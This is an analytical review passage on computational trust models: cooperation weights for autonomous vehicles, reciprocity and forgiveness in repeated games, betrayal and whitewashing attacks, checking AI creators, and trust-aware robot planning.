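The cars of Pan and colleagues learn from a reward that combines their own interests with those of the vehicles around them:

reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × neighbours' reward

Here λ is the cooperation weight. At 0 the car learns to serve only itself, and at 1 it learns to serve only its neighbours. Trust sets the weight:

λ = (trust − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

The trust threshold τ is 0.4 in the simulations, and the weight λ is 0 whenever trust is below it. A stranger starts with a trust level of 0.5, which gives a λ of about 0.17. λ rises to 0.5 at a trust level of 0.7 and to 0.83 at 0.9. After a partner helps five times in a row, the car's own reward, including its penalty for following too closely, makes up less than 1 per cent of the mixture.

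The neighbours' reward is an average weighted by trust. Suppose two vehicles are nearby, and the only thing wrong for either is its speed. The reward formula assumes that everyone wants to drive at 30 metres per second, so a vehicle doing 29 has a reward of −1 and one doing 25 has a reward of −5. If the car's trust in the first is 0.9 and in the second 0.3, the weighted average is

(0.9 × −1 + 0.3 × −5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = −2

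An unweighted average would be −3. The car weights each second of the trusted driver's time three times as heavily as a second of the distrusted driver's.

Because the formula divides by total trust, only relative trust matters in this average. Two neighbours who both have a trust level of 0.3 count exactly as they would if both had 0.9. The overall level of trust matters only through λ, which depends on the car's trust in one neighbour, but the formula doesn't specify which one. In the example, if the car uses its trust in the first driver, λ is 0.83 and the car is almost selfless. If it uses its trust in the second, λ is 0 and the car is completely selfish. Averaging the two trust levels gives a λ of 0.33.

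The neighbours' rewards are also hard to calculate on a real road. A simulator can calculate them because it gives every driver the same desired speed. A real car can measure how fast a person is driving but not how fast they want to drive, and someone who likes to drive at 25 metres per second loses no reward by doing so. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that another driver's goals are generally hidden, so concern for that driver can realistically cover only what an observer can infer, such as safety and comfort. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) estimated drivers' rewards from recorded traffic using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains the observed behaviour. This can reveal what drivers typically want, but a particular driver may want something else.

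Making the reward depend on trust also gives the car an incentive to trust its neighbours less. If the car's own reward is −1 and its neighbours' is −5, the car receives −3 when λ is 0.5. If a neighbour then does something unhelpful and λ drops to 0, the car receives −1. The formula does not prevent a learning car from raising its reward by provoking neighbours into behaviour that lowers its trust in them.

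A reward shapes the policy only during training. Once trained, the policy can treat trusted and distrusted drivers differently only if its inputs distinguish them. Pan and colleagues list recent speeds, positions, lanes, routes and traffic density as inputs, but not trust levels. The policy may still recognise an erratic driver from recent movements, but any learner with a memory could do the same. The trust level itself has to act through another part of the system to influence a trained car.

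### Switching games at a threshold

The other part is a decision module that uses game theory. When a car considers changing lanes, it compares its trust in the vehicle that would end up behind it with the threshold of 0.4. If its trust is at or above the threshold, the car plays a cooperative game; otherwise, it plays a non-cooperative one. In both games, the car can change lanes or stay where it is, and the other vehicle can accelerate, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes.

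In the cooperative game, each combination of moves has one joint payoff, and the car picks the combination that is best for the pair. In the non-cooperative game, each vehicle has its own payoffs. The car estimates how likely each response is and makes the move with the best expected result.

Suppose changing lanes is worth 5 to the car if the other vehicle slows down and −10 if it doesn't, while staying put is worth 2. In the non-cooperative game, the car changes lanes only if it estimates a more than 80 per cent chance that the other vehicle will slow down. In the cooperative game, it changes lanes whenever the best joint action is for it to change lanes and the other vehicle to slow down, because it assumes the other driver will cooperate. A trust level just above 0.4 is then enough for a lane change that would otherwise require 80 per cent confidence.

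It is unclear whether the cars ever play the cooperative game with people. In the formula, the choice of game depends only on trust, but according to the accompanying text, a cooperative game forms only after another automated car replies to an invitation, which a human driver cannot do. If the simulation enforces this condition, the car plays non-cooperatively with every human, however much it trusts them, and its trust in people matters only through the reward.

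### When only the last act counts

With the published settings, the threshold also makes the car respond only to a driver's latest act. At an update rate of 0.6, a helpful act multiplies trust by 0.4 and then adds 0.6, which always takes it above the threshold, while an unhelpful act always takes it below. The car therefore cooperates after every helpful act and stops cooperating after every unhelpful one, as Tit for Tat does.

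With a threshold of 0.4, the lowest update rate that has this effect is 0.6. In general, the rate must be at least as large as both the threshold τ and 1 − τ. At a rate of 0.5, a driver with a trust level of 0.9 would still be at 0.45 after one lapse, so the car would keep cooperating.

The driver's history affects how much the car cooperates after a helpful act. With these settings, λ after such an act is (1 + 2 × old trust) ÷ 3, so it is at least a third and can approach 1. The table compares the published update rate with a slower one for drivers with different records, all starting from a trust level of 0.5.

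| Driver's record | λ at update rate 0.6 | λ at update rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No acts yet | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ten helpful acts | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Ten helpful acts, then one unhelpful | 0 | 0.57 |
| Ten helpful acts, one unhelpful, one helpful | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ten unhelpful acts, then one helpful | 0.33 | 0 |

At the fast rate, a driver who has been helpful ten times and then unhelpful once gets no cooperation, while one who has been unhelpful ten times and then helpful once gets some. At the slow rate, the first driver gets some cooperation and the second gets none. Trust near 1 falls below the threshold only after nine unhelpful acts in a row, and trust near 0 rises above it only after five helpful ones.

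The obvious alternative to the cars' game switch is a rule that copies the neighbour's last act and keeps no trust level. If that rule did equally well, the cars' success would come from reacting quickly, and the accumulated record would add little. The slow rate would better test whether a record is worth keeping.

### Trust-gated reciprocity

Trust can also control how strongly an agent responds to what its partner does. Pant and Yu add a term to the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise:

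added utility = 0.20 × trust × (partner's contribution − baseline) × own contribution

In the model, the strength of reciprocity is typically 0.20. If the partner contributes two units more than the baseline, each unit the agent contributes adds 0.36 to its payoff at a trust level of 0.9, but only 0.04 at a trust level of 0.1. If the partner contributes two units less than the baseline, each unit lowers the agent's payoff by the same amounts. Low trust therefore weakens retaliation as well as reward. An agent that distrusts its partner largely ignores what the partner does and contributes whatever is worthwhile for other reasons.

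In Pant and Yu's equation, cooperation increases with trust only while the partner exceeds the baseline, although they state the increase as a general result. If the partner falls short, a more trusting agent cuts its contribution more than a less trusting one would. If the partner does exactly what the agent expected, trust has no effect, so a trusted partner who keeps to the contract gets no more from this term than a distrusted one. In the traffic formula, by contrast, higher trust never lowers the cooperation weight.

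The follow-up report, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, compares a partner's contribution with that partner's own recent average and limits the response with the hyperbolic tangent function. In one of its examples, a software platform scores 18 for stability in each of four quarters, drops to 8 and then returns to 17. The drop provokes almost the strongest possible negative response from app developers. In the next quarter, the average of the previous four is 15.5, so the score of 17 counts as better than usual and produces about 90 per cent of the strongest positive response. The report describes the developers' response in that quarter as still negative, which contradicts its own formula. Because the formula compares partners with their own past, a partner who has always contributed very little never provokes a negative response.

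A more serious problem is that the new term, as printed, no longer includes the agent's own contribution. The partner's behaviour changes the agent's utility by the same amount whatever the agent does, so the term cannot change which action is best for the agent in that period and cannot make the agent reciprocate.

Another term in the same report does connect trust to action by adding the partner's payoff to the agent's utility, weighted by trust and by the agent's dependence on the partner. The agent already gives the partner's payoff a weight equal to that dependence. If dependence is 0.5 and the trust term has a strength of 1, the total weight on the partner's payoff rises from 0.5 at no trust to 1 at full trust. This works much like the cooperation weight in traffic, except that distrust never reduces the weight to zero, because the agent still depends on the partner.

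### Experimenting and listening

Chen and colleagues use trust to change how agents choose actions, and leave each agent's reward based only on its own results. An agent's exploration rate sets how often it tries other actions to learn more about them, instead of choosing ones that have worked before. In Emergent Trust Learning, this rate grows by 10 per cent at each step while trust is fluctuating, up to a maximum of 0.9, and shrinks by 0.5 per cent at each step while trust is steady. It therefore takes about 19 steady steps to reverse the increase from one unsteady step.

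If trust exceeds 0.5 and the situation looks stable, the agent repeats learned behaviour with a probability of 1 minus the exploration rate. Otherwise it does so with a probability equal to the exploration rate. At a rate of 0.1, a trusting agent in a stable situation repeats learned behaviour 90 per cent of the time and a wary one 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues intend trust to favour learned behaviour, but above a rate of 0.5 their formula makes the trusting agent less likely than the wary one to repeat it. At the maximum rate of 0.9, the trusting agent does so only 10 per cent of the time.

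Even when the rule works as intended, higher trust doesn't by itself make an agent more cooperative. An agent in the food tower that has learned to take two units will take them more reliably when its trust is high. The agents have to learn to cooperate, and they have an advantage over the cars of Pan and colleagues because their trust level is one of their inputs. They can learn that restraint works better when trust is high and caution works better when it is low, without a designer setting that relationship in advance.

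Trust can also filter information. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022), agents on a square grid must all settle on the value 1, although some start with 0. In each round, every agent sends its value to its neighbours and then picks at random from its own value and those it received. A faulty agent always sends 0. A corner agent has two neighbours, so if one is faulty, the corner agent has at least a one in three chance of picking the wrong value in each round, and may then pass it on.

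Each agent marks every neighbour as trusted or distrusted and picks only from its own value and those of the neighbours it trusts. In an example with nine agents, one is faulty, and its three neighbours stop trusting it within two steps. The eight reliable agents then agree on 1. Without the marks, 0 spreads across the whole grid.

Fung and colleagues' agents learn by trial and error when to change a mark. They gain a point when they and their neighbours hold the right value and lose one otherwise. Their only input is their current set of marks, so they cannot notice during a run that a neighbour has started to send wrong values. They learn over many runs which neighbour to ignore, which helps only if the same neighbour stays faulty. The marks change during a run, but they do not track how each neighbour behaves.

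A filter limits a partner's influence without making the agent less generous. It suits messages better than physical encounters, since a car can disregard the position a distrusted vehicle broadcasts but still has to avoid the vehicle. Filtering also discards correct information. An agent that distrusts all its neighbours keeps the value it started with, even if that value is wrong.

### Fixed weights and social value orientation

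An agent can take others' interests into account without tracking trust. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own rewards against someone else's. Researchers often express it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0 degrees a person is selfish, at 45 degrees they weigh both rewards equally, and at 90 degrees they care only about the other person. At −45 degrees they are competitive and want to come out ahead. The angle describes the same trade-off as λ. In the traffic simulations, a stranger's λ of 0.17 corresponds to about 11 degrees, and a λ of 0.83 to about 79 degrees. But λ cannot be negative, so those cars never become competitive.

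*SocialDriveGen* argues that an angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, themselves included. An angle also ignores how evenly people share, so at 45 degrees a split of three points each is as good as a split of five and one. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines social value orientation with a separate preference for fairness to account for this.

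Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, gave all the automated cars in a simulated merge the same fixed angle, which set how selfish or altruistic they were. They trained cars at many angles and kept the angle that led to the fewest crashes and failed merges, which lay between selfishness and complete altruism. Their formula separates concern for human drivers from concern for other automated cars, and their main version weights the two equally. Because nobody knows how considerate a given human driver will be, the automated cars compromise whatever the human does.

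An agent can adjust to a partner without changing its cooperation weight. These cars observe the recent actions of nearby vehicles, so they can learn that a driver who keeps accelerating is unlikely to yield, and plan for it, while giving that driver's interests the same weight as before.

The same simulations suggest how much harm withdrawing cooperation can do. Toghi and colleagues designed the scene so that several automated cars had to help. When all of them were altruistic, 12.2 per cent of merges failed, compared with 74.4 per cent when only one was. In a scene like this, a few cars that turned selfish after one odd move by the merging driver could make the merge fail. Similarly, in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, uniform courtesy worked better than uneven courtesy with the same average for two of the five courtesy strategies tested. Dynamic trust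 makes courtesy uneven, so it has to direct that courtesy well enough to make up for any such loss.

Schwarting and colleagues use social value orientation to predict what other drivers will do. Their system predicts how a driver would move for each of a range of possible orientation angles, then finds the angle whose predicted path best matches the driver's actual path. It updates this estimate during the interaction. They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on a highway in the United States and compared them with a baseline model that treats other cars as moving obstacles. Assuming every driver was selfish reduced the squared position error by about 5 per cent. Using the best fixed angle for each interaction reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle reduced it by 25 per cent.

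Updating cut the error by about 8 per cent compared with the best fixed angle, which is a demanding baseline because it was fitted separately to each interaction. But this result covers only how well the system predicted recorded drivers, and better predictions need not lead to better merges. In one recording, a driver appeared selfish at first, more considerate a few seconds later when they dropped back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car had merged. The driver's values probably didn't change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate must partly reflect the situation.

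An estimate of orientation can lead to the opposite action from a trust level. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the automated car of Schwarting and colleagues waits for two selfish drivers and then turns in front of an altruistic one, who slows down. The car takes advantage of that driver's consideration. A car that follows the trust formula would instead give the considerate driver's interests more weight, which would make it more willing to wait. The table lists this difference and two others.

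| What the other driver does | Fixed weight | Trust-based weight at the published settings | Estimated orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Concern stays the same | Concern rises | Car expects more yielding and may go first |
| Blocks the car once after a long good record | Concern stays the same | Concern drops to zero until the next helpful act | Car expects less yielding and may wait |
| Holds a steady speed and affects nobody | Concern stays the same | Concern drops to zero | Estimate becomes less certain |

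The last row reflects an advantage of estimating orientation over using a binary trust signal, which cannot represent uncertainty. In a simulation by Schwarting and colleagues, the system's estimate was uncertain before two cars began to interact, settled close to the true angle during the merge and became uncertain again afterwards.

Matching a partner's consideration may be the wrong aim when only one vehicle can go first. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a machine driver at an intersection to aim for angles that add up to about 90 degrees, with one party assertive and the other accommodating. If the total approaches 180 degrees, both are being too polite, and the machine should go. If it approaches 0, the machine should slow down. Two cars that each gave the other a λ of 0.95 would have angles of about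 87 degrees, for a total of 174. Under the trust formula, three helpful acts from a stranger are enough to produce that weight. The prompt is a designer's rule and doesn't prove that complementary styles work best, but high trust on both sides could cause delay in this case.

Some direct evidence supports changing the weights. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes a system that revises its estimates of human drivers' preferences from their behaviour and adjusts how much weight it gives each vehicle's effect on the group. Without the adaptive weights, the average success rate fell by 7.5 per cent. In one intersection example, a self-interested human driver kept accelerating and caused a collision when the weights were fixed, but all the vehicles got through safely when the weights adapted. These results show that the system performs worse without the updates, but not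 that it outperforms well-tuned fixed weights.

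## What happens when both sides adjust to each other

When an agent withdraws cooperation, a partner that also keeps a trust level records an unhelpful act, trusts the agent less and may withdraw its own cooperation. One mistake can therefore lead two agents to withhold cooperation from each other, even though both would do better by cooperating.

### One misread act

Suppose two agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each averages its partner's acts into a trust level and, like the cars of Pan and colleagues, cooperates only if trust is at least 0.4. Otherwise it defects. A distrustful car may defensively keep its lane, which doesn't help a neighbouring car that needs a gap. If that neighbour followed the same rule, it would lower its own trust.

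Suppose the agents use an update rate of 0.6 and have cooperated for so long that each one's trust is just below 1. Agent A then misreads a cooperative act as a defection. Its trust drops to just below 0.4, so it defects in the next round while agent B still cooperates. B's cooperation raises A's trust to 0.76, but A's defection lowers B's trust to just below 0.4. In the following round B defects and A cooperates, and they keep alternating. Each earns 5 and 0 points in turn, an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would earn from mutual cooperation.

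A second misread ends the alternation. If the agent that suffered the latest defection reads it as cooperation, both agents cooperate again. If the other agent reads its partner's cooperation as defection, both fall below the threshold together. From then on both defect, and each sees only defection unless it misreads one as cooperation, so trust sinks towards 0. Each agent's distrust is well calibrated, since its partner defects every time, but each defects only because it distrusts the other.

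If mistakes are rare and equally common in both directions, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns defecting. The players average 2.25 points each, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes the same outcome for two Tit for Tat players whose actions sometimes go wrong.

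With an update rate of 0.1, one misread lowers trust from 1 to 0.9 and has no other effect. Even two strangers who start at 0.5 would both stop cooperating only after each had misread the other's first three acts. But if they do come to distrust each other deeply, each has to see five cooperative acts in a row, instead of one, before it cooperates again.

The slow rate also lets a partner who knows the rule exploit the agent. By defecting whenever trust will stay at 0.4 or above, and cooperating otherwise, the partner can defect in about 55 per cent of rounds without ever losing the agent's cooperation. The partner then earns about 4.1 points per round and the agent about 1.4, little more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. At still slower rates, the partner can defect in close to 60 per cent of rounds, because trust stays near the partner's long-run rate of cooperation,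 and a rate of 40 per cent is enough to keep the agent cooperating.

### Forgiving errors without inviting exploitation

One remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) uses this idea against computers that alternate between sending clean and corrupted data. It defines a trust rule as resistant if a run of bad acts lowers trust more than an equally long run of good acts raises it. Plain averaging passes this test whenever trust is above 0.5, because trust then has more room to fall than to rise. The exploiter in the example avoids this larger drop by keeping trust between 0.4 and 0.5.

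Separate rates for good and bad acts can do better, but their sizes matter.

| Rate for bad acts | Rate for good acts | Effect of one misread between trusting agents | Share of rounds in which a partner can defect and keep the agent's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Endless alternation | None |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No defection | About 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Permanent mutual defection | None |
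| 0.3 | 0.1 | No defection | About 22% |

With rates of 0.6 and 0.1, the agents take turns defecting for three rounds and then both defect permanently, because one cooperative act no longer repairs the damage. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 work much better. Trust near 1 stays above the threshold after two bad acts in a row, and a calculating partner gets away with less than half as many defections as under plain slow averaging. But these benefits depend on how often mistakes happen. If an agent misreads one cooperative act in ten, its trust in a fully cooperative partner averages only 0.75, and two misreads in a row then push that trust below the threshold.

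Security researchers have tested harsher rules. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a device's present behaviour once its score turns negative. Trust collapses at once and recovers slowly. The simulated attackers alternate between good and bad periods on a schedule, so the test does not show how two devices would behave if they judged each other this way.

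Another remedy is to cooperate occasionally despite low trust, as Generous Tit for Tat does. When two fast-updating agents take turns defecting, only one is due to retaliate in each round. If that agent forgives one time in three, the cycle ends after two retaliations on average.

Too much forgiveness makes defection profitable. A partner who defects once immediately gains 2 points, by earning 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 points if the agent retaliates in the next round. If the agent forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − *g*), which exceeds the gain only when *g* is below one third. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same tradeoff in a simulated population, where success depends on returning quickly to cooperation after a mistake without letting defectors gain too much.

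Forgiveness also ends mutual defection between fast-updating agents, since one cooperative act restores trust. It may fail between slow-updating agents. If each agent cooperates in one round out of ten, trust on both sides stays around 0.1, far below the threshold.

An agent can also wait for more evidence. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an isolated mistake does no harm, but a partner can defect every other round without punishment. Longterm TFT, the strategy in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), uses the whole history instead. It counts how often the partner defected after the agent cooperated and compares the count with the number expected from the known noise level.

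Suppose noise turns one act in ten into a defection, and the agent allows the partner's defections to exceed the expected number by two standard deviations. After the agent has cooperated 100 times, the expected number is 10 and the limit is 16. After 10,000 times, the expected number is 1,000 and the limit is 1,060, so the extra defections allowed fall from 6 per cent of rounds to 0.6 per cent. However, a long record also slows the agent's response to a real change. After 10,000 rounds with exactly the expected number of defections, a partner could defect about 67 times in a row before the agent reacted. The strategy also requires the noise rate, which is hard to measure on a road.

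People tend to wait for more evidence before retaliating, too. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In most of the games, the computer reversed one choice in eight. When the payoffs in these games could sustain cooperation, players still cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection. In games without such errors, they did so in 13 to 42 per cent. The successful strategies didn't retaliate after one defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner.

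Checking a partner's actions less often can also help. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, define trust as reduced checking. Their trusting player starts with Tit for Tat, which requires checking every act. Once the partner's cooperative acts outnumber its defections by a set margin, the player cooperates unconditionally and checks only occasionally. If it catches a defection, it returns to Tit for Tat. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, add mistakes to this model. A player who checks a quarter of the time misses three quarters of its partner's accidental defections, so most of them don't provoke retaliation. In their analysis, a moderate error rate made this kind of trust useful even in games with little temptation to defect.

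### Escaping distrust

Distrust is hard to correct because people who withhold trust get less evidence that they were wrong. In the *Why So Cynical?* experiment, people watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. People who always learned what the stranger would have done became less cynical than those who found out only when they chose to trust.

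An agent can gather such evidence by exploring, that is, by occasionally cooperating with a partner it distrusts. *Optimism brings accurate perception in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) recommends that cooperators keep playing with suspected defectors to some extent, and warns against judging them on a single game. Exploring at random in every situation is riskier, because the agent will sometimes defect for no reason against a partner it trusts, which may start the conflict it wants to avoid.

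Exploration should therefore increase when trust is low. Chen and colleagues' rule has this effect on an agent stuck in steady distrust. The agent repeats learned behaviour less often as its exploration rate falls.

### Partners who build trust to betray it

Han and colleagues also model a player that exploits reduced checking by cooperating until it has earned trust and then defecting in every round. If the trusting player checks a quarter of the time, the betrayer exploits it for four rounds on average, including the round in which it is caught. With the usual payoffs, the betrayer earns 8 points more in those rounds than it would by cooperating. Both players then defect, and the betrayer earns 2 points less per round than it would under mutual cooperation, so it comes out ahead only if fewer than four rounds remain after discovery. Frequent checks and long relationships both protect the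 trusting player.

Quick recovery of trust makes repeated betrayal easier. In a simulation from *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), a computer that performed well on five tasks reached a trust level of 0.82. It then gave false feedback and lost trust, but four more tasks brought it back to 0.80. Adding a forgetting factor and a "circuit breaker" that reacted to the betrayal made the recovery much slower.

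People may be poorly protected against partners who become less generous. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* reports on repeated games in which one partner went from generous to average and another from mean to average. Participants invested more in the partner who improved but didn't invest less in the one who got worse. This is contrary to the usual negativity bias, perhaps because a good first impression made the decline look less serious.

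A partner can also escape its record by returning under a new identity, which security researchers call whitewashing. In the two-agent example, a stranger starts with a trust level of 0.5. At the slow rate, the agent cooperates three times before it stops trusting a stranger who always defects. The stranger earns 15 points instead of 9 and can start again under another name, so whitewashing is unprofitable only if the stranger must give up more than 6 points for each new identity. At the fast rate, the stranger can exploit the agent for only one round and gains 2 extra points.

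Starting strangers below the threshold would remove this profit, but two agents that both did so would never begin to cooperate. *Words are not Wind* (2023) likewise warns that initial distrust has "sudden catastrophic consequences" for players who cooperate only by mutual arrangement. Making new identities hard to obtain or keeping the stakes low in early encounters avoids this problem.

Whitewashing can even discredit honest partners. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) simulates buyers who post one unfair rating a day, each from a new account. One tested system uses Beta distributions to filter out ratings that conflict with a seller's calculated reputation. A long honest record produces a narrow distribution, which the filter can easily reject, while a single rating produces a wide one that is compatible with almost any reputation. As false ratings accumulated,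 the system became more likely to reject honest buyers than the throwaway accounts. The other tested systems resisted the attack.

### Trust without a trust variable

Cooperation can also emerge between agents that have no trust rule. In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let two agents learn to play the trust game. A trustor starts with one unit of money and may invest it in a trustee. The investment triples, and the trustee either returns half, leaving each player with 1.5 units, or keeps all 3, leaving the trustor with nothing. In a single game a selfish trustee would keep the money, so a selfish trustor wouldn't invest.

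The agents use Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that stores an estimated long-run value for every action in every situation. After acting, an agent revises the value of what it did:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The situation is the outcome of the previous round, and the players swap roles every round.

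With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, trust declines for about the first 100 rounds, as trustees learn that betrayal is profitable and trustors learn not to invest. Betrayal then stops being profitable because trustees have no money to keep, so they begin to favour reciprocity. Trustors respond by investing again, and the two habits reinforce each other. After about a million rounds, trustees prefer to reciprocate in every situation, while trustors invest after reciprocity and withhold money after betrayal.

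This works only with a small α and a large γ. If α is 0.9, each round overwrites most of what the agent has learned, and if γ is 0.1, future investment is worth too little to discourage betrayal. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports the same pattern in learners that also respond to reputation, where raising the learning rate turned high cooperation into complete defection. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, trust also depends on how the money is split. The trustor has to get back at least what it invested, and the trustee has to keep at least a fifth of the tripled sum. Trust is highest when the trustee keeps half or more. More random exploration steadily reduces trust, as the misread acts in the two-agent example would suggest.

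These results show that long-term partners can learn to cooperate without a separate trust level. The learned policy still depends on the partner's last act, so it contains a very short record of the partner. The simulation also makes distrust easier to escape than it would be in life, because even when the trustor doesn't invest, it learns whether the trustee would have reciprocated. In *Why So Cynical?*, this kind of feedback made people less cynical.

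An explicit trust level is more useful when partners meet only briefly, like two drivers merging once, because they can't practise together over many rounds. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes agents that hold explicit beliefs about whether a partner is selfish, altruistic or reciprocating. These agents often identify a selfish partner after a few interactions.

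Adding a trust level to a learner doesn't guarantee that trust will last. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Q-learning investors a running trust level for each trustee, with an update rate of 0.05. In some settings, trust declined as the agents kept learning, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the simulations ran for 36,000 rounds instead of 12,000, trust kept falling in two of three settings and recovered late in the third.

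It is also uncertain whether people learn to trust this way. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the approach lacks direct behavioural tests and that other learning models might reproduce the same patterns.

### Trusting or checking an AI system

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of trust as reduced checking to users of AI systems and the companies that create them. A creator makes either a safe system, which costs an extra 0.5 per round, or an unsafe one, which incurs a penalty. The creator earns 4 from each adoption. A user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Each check reduces the user's payoff by *k*, which represents the time and effort of verifying an output or looking up an audit.

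Users choose among five strategies. The table shows their average payoffs per round over ten rounds, using the paper's main settings.

| User's strategy | With a safe creator | With an unsafe creator |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round and adopt while the system is safe | 4 − *k* | −0.08 − *k* |
| As above, but check a quarter of the time after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475*k* | −0.08 − *k* |
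| As above, but give up and check a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds | 4 − *k* | −0.08 − 0.475*k* |

A user who checks every round avoids an average loss of 0.72 per round when the creator is unsafe. Checking every round therefore beats blind adoption only if the share of unsafe creators exceeds *k* ÷ 0.72, where *k* is the amount each check takes off the user's payoff. This threshold is 14 per cent when *k* is 0.1 and 69 per cent when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 1, checking every round is worse than blind adoption even if every creator is unsafe.

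Creators respond to how many users check. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe creator earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe creator. It earns only 0.39 per round from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first of the ten rounds. If every user is willing to adopt at first, unsafe development earns more than safe development only when more than about 89 per cent of users never check, so a small minority who check can protect the rest.

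Bashir and colleagues first assume very large populations in which successful strategies spread. They identify three simple stable outcomes:

- Users avoid AI and creators make unsafe systems, if unsafe AI harms users.
- Users adopt unsafe systems without checking, if these still benefit them and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety.
- Users adopt safe systems without checking, if the penalty is higher than the cost of safety.

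The simulations of these populations used a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When the checking cost was low, creators converged on safety, and the most common users were those who gave up after three unsafe rounds. At a checking cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking because creators were safe, creators turned unsafe because few users checked, and checking then became worthwhile again. At a checking cost of 1, most users at first adopted blindly, creators exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

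When checking is cheap, the safe outcome may be temporary. While creators are safe, users who never check save a little money, so their share should grow until unsafe development becomes profitable again. The payoffs also allow a balance in which about 89 per cent of users never check and 11 per cent check every round. Bashir and colleagues rule out this mixture, but their reason applies only if unsafe AI still benefits users, and in these simulations it harms them.

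Q-learning made safety more robust. When 100 users and 100 creators learned from their own results, enough users kept trusting creators and checking occasionally to keep most creators safe at a cost of 1. At a cost of 2, this strategy died out, creators became unsafe and users stopped adopting. When agents explored ten times as often, 56 per cent of creators stayed safe even at a cost of 2. Exploration helps here because agents choose a strategy for all ten rounds at once, so trying strategies at random keeps some users who check in the population. In *Decoding trust*, exploration hurts because it consists of random single moves, which can break up a cooperative pair.

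Each creator in this model is either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so it cannot build trust and then betray it. This restriction matters little at the published costs, because a creator that turned unsafe after three rounds would earn about 24 in total from a user who trusts and occasionally checks, compared with 35 for staying safe. If safety cost more than about 2.1 per round, roughly half the creator's revenue, switching would earn more.

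## How an agent can plan around the trust people place in it

In Bashir and colleagues' simulations, users and companies adjust to each other by finding out which strategies work. An agent can also plan ahead if it can estimate how much a person trusts it and predict how its next action will change that trust. It can then choose actions that lead the person to rely on it when that helps and to step in when it doesn't.

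### Trust as a hidden state

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such an agent for a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object. The team earns points as follows.

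| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

To maximise the score, a person should leave the glass to the robot only if they think its chance of success is better than 75 per cent, and the can only if they think it is better than 67 per cent. Leaving a bottle to the robot can't lower the score. A person may therefore trust the robot enough to leave it a bottle but not the glass.

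Chen and colleagues treat human trust as a hidden state between 1 and 7. They call their model a trust-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for planning when part of the situation is hidden.

One part of the model describes how trust changes after each object:

next trust = α × present trust + β + random noise

The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), so this is a linear Gaussian model. The values of α and β depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 1.4 after a success. On average, trust of 3 then rises to 3.8, and trust of 6 rises to 6.2. If both values are 0.6 after a failure, 3 falls to 2.4 and 6 falls to 4.2. These values are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the data, where people with high trust gained the least trust from a success and lost the most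 from a failure. The running average of Pan and colleagues is a special case with no noise and the same update rate for every outcome.

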